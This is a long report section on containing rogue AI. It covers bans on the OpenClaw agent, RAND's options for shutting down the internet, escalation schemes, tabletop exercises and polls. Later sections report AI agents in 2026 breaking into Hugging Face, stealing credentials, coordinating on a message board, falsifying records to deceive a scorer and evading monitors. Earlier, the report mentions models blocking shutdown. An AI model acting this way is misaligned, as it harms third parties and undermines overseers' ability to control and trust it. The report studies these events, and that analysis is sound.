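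The restrictions of 2026 concerned agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program released in November 2025 by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It can sort email and make bookings but needs unusually broad access to private data. According to an Ars Technica report excerpted by SoylentNews, Jason Grad, who runs the internet company Massive, told his 20 employees in January to keep it off company hardware, before any of them had installed it. His policy was to "mitigate first, investigate second". Within weeks, Massive had tested OpenClaw on isolated machines and released a product that helps OpenClaw agents browse the web, but it still barred the agent from its own systems unless protections were in place.

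China's government followed in March by warning agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers. According to The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, some notices also covered personal phones on company networks, and one ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required prior approval. The newspaper also mentions official concern about a "loss of control", but this seems to refer to the Communist Party's control over an important technology.

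An official Chinese security database advised other users to grant OpenClaw minimum permissions, limit its exposure to the internet, avoid administrator accounts and keep activity logs switched on, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. At the same time, a district of Shenzhen was proposing subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for OpenClaw applications. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said people were adopting such agents faster than regulators could respond.

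The institutions in these cases acted on privacy and security concerns, sometimes before any harm had occurred. This suggests that they will shut out an AI system on limited evidence if doing so causes them little trouble and is easy to reverse. The cases are much weaker evidence of how institutions would treat a system that was gathering power, because none of these systems resisted exclusion. In Italy, people got around the block of their own accord. A system trying to stay connected might find many willing helpers, especially if it was useful to them.

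### Shutting down the internet

A ban by one employer or country cannot stop a system that is already running on computers around the world. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do against such a system. He assumed that the system posed an imminent, catastrophic threat and considered three options that might have worldwide reach and that the country might carry out alone at short notice.

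One is to shut down the internet, so that the system can't copy itself further or coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three ways of doing this:

- **Routing.** Networks tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need simultaneous control of nearly all these companies, many of them foreign, and automatic monitoring might reverse the change.
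- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States, which may make this the most practical target. Other computers store copies of the records, however, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI system could also use the numerical addresses directly.
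- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points, where networks connect, and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables, as well as satellites and private links.

Vermeer concludes that interfering with routing or domain names might work for a time, but complete physical disconnection is probably infeasible. Any of these measures would disrupt financial systems, traffic control, public safety and military operations. None would remove the AI system, and people would have to search for it without using the internet.

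A partial shutdown could still help. Gruetzemacher points out that responders can disrupt a system without cutting every connection, though the system would probably continue to spread. Slower connections would do the most harm to a system whose copies have to exchange large amounts of data, and much less if each copy could work alone on a couple of servers.

### A nuclear pulse

Vermeer's second option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The resulting electromagnetic pulse would induce high voltages in wires on the ground, which can damage the electronics connected to them.

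The damage the pulse would do is very uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

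The pulse would be more likely to disable electricity grids. This could deprive the AI system of power, but it would also cripple the infrastructure that people need to survive and to fight back. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts the option is viable. If the authorities knew which data centres were running the system, they could cut the power to those instead.

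### Using AI against AI

The remaining option is to release software that spreads from computer to computer the way the rogue system does. Vermeer describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea from his colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto machines and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the system's copies and delete them.

Both the vermin and a hunter/killer AI would need advanced hacking abilities, and the vermin would have to adapt fast enough to survive attacks by a more intelligent opponent. An off-switch would help people remove the vermin afterwards, but the rogue system might discover it and use it first. A hunter/killer AI would be harder to control. If its makers restrict it enough to be safe, it may lose to an unrestricted opponent, but without those restrictions it may become a second rogue system. Its makers could,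 however, give it whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal computing time.

Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but they do not exist yet and he calls them highly speculative. He suggests combining the options by using the software first, then shutting down the internet, and using the nuclear pulse only as a last resort. The software comes first because a tool that spreads through the internet can't reach many machines once the internet is down.

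Vermeer's pessimism applies to unilateral global action. He deliberately left out local measures such as isolating parts of a network or cutting the power to particular data centres. He also thinks governments and companies would have more options if they planned and coordinated before a crisis. The weak results for the extreme measures are therefore mainly a reason to prepare the smaller ones and, as he stresses, to prevent such a crisis.

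### Matching the response to the incident

Gruetzemacher offers a scheme for deciding which measures to use. It treats adversarial loss of control, in which a system resists, differently from accidental loss of control.

He proposes graduated escalation against an adversarial system. Officials would begin with limited measures and move to harsher ones if these fail, and each step would need approval at a higher level. They would keep every measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, but here the steps are meant more to keep the response proportionate than to signal to an enemy.

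For accidents, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected. He thinks that companies and regulators could introduce such devices now without much political difficulty, whereas escalation needs authorisation at the level of national security.

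He then divides incidents into three classes by how much disruption they justify:

| Class | Disruption justified | Escalation against a system that resists | Circuit breakers for accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic off-switches, isolated environments, compulsory human approval |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying compute | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks |
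| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting power and industrial production | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting cross-border links |

The retailer's forty servers would need at most a Class 0 response. A Class 2 response could interrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases in which humanity was about to lose all its power, and he generally advises against triggering it automatically.

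False alarms limit where circuit breakers can be used. A circuit breaker that checks a system once a minute and wrongly detects an emergency once in a million checks would trip by mistake about once every two years, since a year has 525,600 minutes. A trading platform could tolerate a ten-minute interruption that often, but a national power grid could not.

Gruetzemacher suggests moving up a class when the damage from the incident is roughly as great as the damage the stronger measures would cause. This rule works well for an accident whose harm is visible, but badly for a system that has just escaped, because it may have done no damage yet. He describes the time just after an escape as a short period in which containment is still possible. Officials would do better to compare the damage a measure would cause with the harm they expect it to prevent.

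The scheme also depends on responders being able to tell an accident from an adversary, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification to other researchers. Responders could partly avoid this problem by starting with a measure that suits both, such as isolating the affected machines for an hour while they investigate. But circuit breakers offer little help with what he calls "slow capture", in which people gradually come to depend on AI systems and forget how to manage without them. Disconnecting the systems would then cause much of the harm.

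### Removing the threat before reconnecting

Because copies may survive containment, Gruetzemacher requires officials to neutralise the threat before they lift restrictions.

After an accident, responders may only need to switch off the mechanism that let several agents coordinate. Computers could then restart in a "safe mode" with limited functions while engineers check them. An adversarial system could be much harder to remove. For example, it might have hidden its weights in pieces on consumer devices, along with a small program to restart it once the restrictions ended.

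Gruetzemacher would use Vermeer's hunting software at this stage because, unlike containment measures, it doesn't immediately cut off power or connections. But if the network is still down, technicians would have to install the software separately on each isolated machine or group of machines.

The surest methods would be to replace the affected equipment or leave the restrictions in place indefinitely. Gruetzemacher expects governments to reject both unless the damage was already close to existential, because the shutdown does more harm each day it lasts.

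Officials would probably reconnect networks before they were certain that no copy of the system survived. Suppose they estimate a 10% chance that a copy survives, and that its return would do as much harm as 50 more days of shutdown. A search that extends the shutdown by two days and halves the risk is worthwhile, because it prevents an expected 2.5 days' worth of harm. A second such search would prevent only 1.25 days' worth, so they should reconnect with a 5% risk remaining. If the system's return could be catastrophic, they should search for much longer, but the public would be suffering from the shutdown and could not see the danger.

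### Would containment deter an AI system?

Gruetzemacher expects preparations for containment to deter AI systems from trying to take control. Some would make containment physically harder to defeat. Robots could be designed to stop working unless people regularly authorised them to continue, and power stations could have manual shutdown controls that no hacker can bypass. Other preparations, such as emergency supplies of food and medicine, would help people survive a shutdown of networks or power. They would also make the threat of a shutdown more credible, since a leader is more likely to order one if citizens can cope with it.

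He offers no experiment to support the claim, but arithmetic shows when it could be true. Suppose a system assigns a value of 100 to a successful attack, 0 to a failed one and 10 to obeying people. An attack with a 20% chance of success has an expected value of 20, so the system attacks. If better containment reduces the chance to 5%, the expected value falls to 5, and the system obeys.

The result changes if the developer plans to replace the system next month and obedience is worth only 1. The system then does better to attack even with a 5% chance of success, and containment would have to push that chance below 1% to deter it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that systems expecting replacement might take large risks. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* similarly describes a system that flees rather than risk designing a successor that might not share its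 goals.

A system that has a 20% chance of success now and expects a 50% chance next year would prefer to wait. If people announce defences that will cut next year's chance to 5%, it has a reason to attack at once. People would still be better off than if they had done nothing, because they would face a 20% risk instead of 50%, but the attack would come sooner. Building the defences while no system has a realistic chance of success would be safer.

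A system might also deter containment by making it more harmful to people. Hospitals or power grids could come to depend on the system simply because it is useful, and leaders would then hesitate to disconnect it. Limiting where AI systems may be deployed, and keeping working substitutes for those already in place, would reduce this danger.

Deterrence also requires a system that weighs its chances of success. Accidents don't involve this, and present models may not do it reliably. In Palisade Research's experiments, models sometimes blocked a shutdown just to finish a set of mathematics problems. Researchers could test Gruetzemacher's claim in a similar experiment by telling some models that a second, independent off-switch exists and checking whether those models interfere less often. The second switch would still stop models that were not deterred by it.

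## Exercises and surveys: what officials and the public say they would do

Containment plans matter only if leaders are willing to use them. To find out what leaders might do, researchers have recorded what officials and analysts recommended in tabletop exercises. Pollsters have asked the public whether AI development should slow or stop.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. Participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet secretaries and other senior officials, and had to advise the president. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

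Fifty people took part: 7 current or former senior officials, 10 current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and other organisations. The mix varied a great deal between runs. All eleven participants in the fourth run came from government, while eleven of the twelve in the third were analysts, nine of them junior.

In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power supplies. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

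The second half takes place a week later. Participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have since spread through computer systems worldwide, and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

### The response depends on who is blamed

The participants' preferred response to the first attack depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Relations with China |
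|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Conflict |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China should join |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks before the agent can spread | Rapid cooperation |

The participants considered these responses incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. In all four runs, they wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI before any crisis. The US government announced a channel for AI incidents more than a year later, in September 2026.

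They also looked for "no-regret" measures, which they would take whoever was responsible:

- strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems;
- isolate data centres that might be compromised;
- prepare plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

Officials can act before they know who the attacker is by taking measures that are useful whoever it is. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that China is responsible and a 40% chance that a rogue AI is. If they mobilise against China at once, they run a 40% risk of antagonising a government whose help they need. Isolating a suspect data centre is useful in both cases, so they can do it on the first day and decide about China later.

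In the exercise, the organisers told participants after a week who was responsible. Real officials might wait much longer to find out. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents belonged to a company that could examine its own records and admit what had happened. If an escaped system were running on stolen servers, there might be no such company, and officials could keep suspecting a foreign government.

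### Shutdowns that participants wanted but could not order

In every run, participants wanted to shut down systems that the attackers might control and to disconnect critical infrastructure before it was compromised, but they doubted that the US government could do this on a large scale. They did not know which systems were most at risk or how to take them offline, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. That list covers entire sectors, such as energy and water, and does not identify which pumps or substations to disconnect.

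Private companies own most of the equipment, and foreign companies made some of it, so the government would need their cooperation at short notice. Some participants suggested building physical off-switches into machines, because a hacked machine might ignore a command sent over a network. In two runs, participants worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights. They also had little idea what their emergency measures would do to the economy and society, and asked for estimates.

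Smith and colleagues report that participants became more willing to take drastic action to stop further attacks, even if it was disruptive, when they did not know whether more were coming. Because they feared new attacks within days, this was closer to preemptive than to preventive action. It is consistent with the theory of when to act early, because an expected second attack increases the loss that a shutdown might prevent. But officials who doubt that a shutdown is feasible may choose another aggressive measure simply because it is available.

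Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, participants in all four runs wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who co-wrote the report on the exercise, doubted in his own study that a nuclear pulse would be viable. A group with two hours to respond has little chance to discover such problems, and a real committee might not have much longer.

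In the two runs that discussed the public's role, some participants thought the government might ask civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that people might destroy equipment the country would need for its recovery.

The findings that appeared in all four runs are the most reliable, because groups of mostly analysts and a group of only government officials reached them separately. They include the importance of attribution, doubts about shutdowns and the wish to cooperate with China against a rogue AI. However, RAND's observers identified these themes from the discussions rather than by counting votes, and RAND made small changes to the scenario and options between runs.

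### Where other groups delayed

Senior officials in Europe were slower to agree that they faced a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large numbers of cyberattacks, and the government had publicly funded the model's developer. In the second half, a rival released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards.

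The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis or a routine problem, and wanted thresholds agreed in advance. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting a failure of government and damaging a company the state regarded as a strategic asset. They could not test the model independently, so they relied on the developer's own account of its risks. They thought international cooperation was necessary but found negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

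The difference from Robot Insurgency probably comes more from the scenarios than from the participants' nationality. RAND's American participants began with 26 deaths, so they did not need to debate whether there was an emergency. In the European scenario, the harm built up through many separate attacks, and the government had a stake in the product. A system that gathered power gradually would be more like the European case. For example, if it first obtained a few passwords and rented servers, and later gained access to a power company, there might be no single event serious enough to make a cabinet act.

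Uncertainty about the attacker can also cause delay. A report on simulated cyberattacks, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), found that participants responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was responsible. One participant wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action". The report's finding is compatible with RAND's finding that uncertainty encouraged aggression, because a government that doesn't know whom to punish has reason to delay retaliation, but also has reason to protect itself quickly if it doesn't know whether another attack is coming. It could isolate its data centres at once and wait to retaliate.

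### When AI is the prize

Some participants in another RAND exercise wanted to speed up AI development. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report from the same series, summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first half, US intelligence learns that China plans to spend $200 billion to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. Definitions vary, but AGI commonly means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In the second half, a leading American company claims to have achieved AGI and asks for government support.

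Participants who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or accelerate America's. Others emphasised safety and were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants often recommended investing more and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

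Their reasoning resembles Fearon's account of preventive war, but the growing power they feared was China rather than an AI system. In Robot Insurgency, participants wanted to disconnect AI agents from infrastructure, whereas in Two Moonshots many of them wanted to give an AI company more money, electricity and data. The exercises came from the same series and had similar formats, so the different scenarios presumably explain much of the difference in responses. A real system gathering power might at first look like the company's breakthrough in Two Moonshots, and officials might help it grow.

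### Who takes part in exercises

RAND chose participants for their careers and knowledge, starting with officials from AI policy offices and national security agencies, then adding people who had shown an interest in AI or whom its own experts recommended. Officials who think the danger is exaggerated probably had less reason to attend, although some might sit on the real committee. The published runs are also a small part of the total. RAND says in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of simulations, while the reports on Robot Insurgency and Two Moonshots cover ten.

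Organisers may also draw stronger conclusions than an invented crisis can support. An exercise can reveal that officials have no plan for a crisis, but not how likely the crisis is. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* is based on a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. CIGI calls its findings preliminary but recommends that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios.

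### What the public says about a pause

Participants in two of the Robot Insurgency runs wanted to know how the public would react. Polls partly answer this, but most of their questions are about slowing or pausing AI development in general. A general pause would be a preventive measure rather than a response to a particular system.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal body set rules. It would also permanently ban "superintelligent" systems, which surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut them down.

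Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey that Public First, a London research firm, ran for Politico. It asked Americans whether to pause or continue developing more advanced AI models. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describe two other polls, which asked about the speed of development.

| Pollster | Date in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
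|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Published about 9 September | More than 1,300 likely voters | The Sanders–Casar bill | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults online | Pause or continue developing more advanced models | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| YouGov for CBS News | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Slowing or stopping AI | Very few want to stop it completely; the general preference is to slow it |
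| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Support for a pause was 20 points higher in the first poll than in the second, too large a difference to be due to chance. Some of it comes from people who gave no opinion, about 7% in the first poll and 22% in the second. Among people with an opinion, 73% favoured the bill in the first poll and 61% favoured a pause in the second, a gap of 12 points. The rest may reflect the samples, since likely voters differ from adults in general, and the wording, since a temporary pause until there are rules is easier to support than one with no stated end.

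Concern about AI crosses party lines, but support for restricting it is uneven. According to Blaze Media, 58% of people who voted for the left in the 2024 presidential election favoured a pause, compared with 44% of those who voted for the right. The Data for Progress poll found a smaller gap on the bill, which 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans supported.

Alarming headlines can also exaggerate how worried people are. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* takes its figure from the Politico poll. The 63% combines the 17% of respondents who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one.

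All four polls followed the July attack on Hugging Face, and the first three took place in a month when AI researchers were publicly warning of extinction. The polls cannot show how much these events changed people's minds. In spring 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 51% of US adults supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it. The 2026 Politico result is similar, so the incidents may not have made a pause much more popular, although the questions differed.

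Public support for human control is broader than support for any particular measure. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But slowing AI conflicts with other things people want. In the CBS News poll, most people said the United States must develop AI faster than China, and most also expected AI to bring medical and scientific breakthroughs. A politician who opposed a pause would emphasise both points, and some supporters of a pause might change their minds.

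Poll respondents can also support a pause in AI development without having to give up a tool they use at work or accept a blackout. They may resist a restriction once it affects them, as some Italians did when they got around the ChatGPT block. To learn whether people would tolerate containment, pollsters would have to describe its effects, such as three days without online banking, and vary how certain they say the danger is.

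### What voters rejected in November 2026

The midterm elections on 3 November provided evidence about votes as well as opinions, though mainly on data centres. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. The poll also found that 76% would oppose a new data centre in their own community.

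Lau and colleagues read the NBC result as an apparent mandate for Congress to address AI policy, but say it is unclear what form this will take. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate exit poll, in which data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The poll also found that people who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose data centres nearby.

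The Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%, as Mills reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). Cygnal's respondents still named AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies, as industries that Democrats should crack down on. The 1% figure is compatible with the exit polls if those polls asked people to rate data centres separately and Cygnal asked them to choose among issues. A voter may call data centres a major factor but choose the economy when asked what mattered most.

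People oppose data centres for many reasons, most of them unrelated to loss of control. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August poll in which survey researchers questioned 1,000 American adults. Asked to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the price of utilities, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

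Local ballots are stronger evidence of commitment than polls, because the results have consequences. Opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local contests, although in a CBS News poll earlier in the year, more people said data centres would be good for local tax revenue than bad for it. Those voters were apparently willing to give up some tax revenue to keep data centres away. But blocking an unbuilt data centre takes nothing away from people who already use AI, while an emergency shutdown could interrupt their work or take their bank's website offline.

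## The 2026 incidents: how firms responded

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI and other developers disclosed further incidents over the following months. In these cases, firms had to decide how to respond to systems that had gained unauthorized access.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to customers, played a smaller part.

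OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give this sequence:

- **8 July:** Agents in the test reach the internet and set up a shared message board.
- **10 July:** One agent finds 14 login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and shares them.
- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face's internal systems and copy private data and source code.
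- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that it has contained an attack by AI agents, but does not know whose they are.
- **19 July:** A security alert at OpenAI leads its staff to stop the test.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly.
- **25 July:** OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model.

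The published dates differ slightly. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR with Redwood Research, describes the attack as winding down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. OpenAI also counts 13 July, because some agents were still copying source code then. Hugging Face wrote that the attacker had moved through its systems "over a weekend", which fits both accounts, since 11 July was a Saturday.

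Hugging Face contained the attack without knowing who was responsible or why. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected computers, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to the police. Its staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Defenders may need such models in an emergency, even though they are hard to contain.

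OpenAI discovered its role in the attack partly by chance. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored, and alerted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Although both companies cooperated, they took four days from the public disclosure to identify the attacker.

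### Warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were exchanging messages, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

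On 5 July, responders found that agents that had overloaded an internal software service had also taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

On 27 June, the responders correctly identified where the activity came from but misjudged its importance. The activity probably looked normal during a hacking test. On 5 July, they treated the problem as a software fault, and the response leaders did not know the message board was significant, although another team had seen agents using it in May. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises these gaps in monitoring and governance.

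OpenAI's account suggests that it delayed stopping the test because the people who could stop it did not have all the information, rather than because stopping would cost the company money. But OpenAI wrote the account itself, so it is weak evidence that commercial pressure played no part.

The response on 19 July was also slow compared with how fast the agents acted. The first shutdowns came about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some that belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

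### What the agents were trying to do

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test, but METR's investigation concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of METR's findings, reports that the agents had developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

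The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not improve the agents' results. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts this, but still names looking up solutions online as a primary cause. Both explanations describe cheating on a test, but METR's makes the agents' behaviour look more strategic, because they were trying to deceive an evaluator and some researched ways of altering the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

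Impossible tasks made the problem worse. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and this 22% made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be unusually persistent, so it kept trying other methods when it should have stopped.

METR's conclusions about motive deserve some caution. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI tools, which they said were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long records. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, so the investigators did not assess the earlier training or OpenAI's response. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. But the investigators saw the agents' written reasoning in full, which outsiders rarely do.

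### Rogue agents, a warning shot or power-seeking?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to calling such agents "rogue", as does Techdirt. The objection has some force because OpenAI asked its models to find advanced ways to break into systems, removed the filters that normally stop them, and gave them tasks that could not be solved honestly. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If "rogue" suggests that the agents acted for reasons of their own, it can distract from OpenAI's decisions.

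OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" because the agents had taken dangerous actions that no human directed. The agents' reasoning supports this, since some recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. One agent hesitated until another posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as authorisation. Others refused to take part, so the instructions did not make the attack inevitable.

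OpenAI later tested how often a model would try to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. This suggests that ordinary safeguards would have prevented much of the behaviour. But developers need to remove some safeguards to measure dangerous abilities, and anyone who stole the weights could remove them all.

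The agents clearly took access beyond what OpenAI allowed. Power-seeking also requires that they wanted this access because it was useful for many goals, which is less obvious because each agent was trying to pass a particular test. However, OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials for the group. A password on the message board could help hundreds of agents with different tasks, which made it valuable for much the same reason that Carlsmith gives.

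It is therefore reasonable to call the attack power-seeking for a narrow purpose, but it isn't evidence that the models aimed to hold power after the test ended. Shutting down the original agents was still not enough to contain the access they had obtained. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of an OpenAI system.

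### What OpenAI paused

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* attributes the training pause to both the attack and early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in OpenAI's safety policy. It is impossible to determine how much each reason contributed to the pause.

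OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them with tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to a different problem, in which OpenAI's agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that problem on 25 September. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which points to the 20 September incident instead.

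| Incident | Detection and disclosure | What the developer paused | How long, and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, public statement on 21 July | The test, the research model, and reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks for that training and until 28 August for the largest run; OpenAI locked away the research model |
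| OpenAI: model reaches the internet, 20 September | Public by 25 September | Training and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days; training resumed without internet access |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authority in internal tests | Public in late September | The planned October release | OpenAI dropped the release and launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic: models break into three organisations, from April | Public on 30 July | External cyber tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |

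The September incident did far less damage than the July attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI responded with a broader pause. The earlier attack had probably made it more willing to act on limited evidence. OpenAI was also under much closer scrutiny by then, so its response may not predict what a developer would do in private.

OpenAI decided for itself when training was safe to resume. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially" exploit while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that a capable agent could find with more effort.

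Outsiders learned that OpenAI had restarted frontier training only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood had reported that a pilot review found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

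### From GPT-6.1 to GPT-6.2

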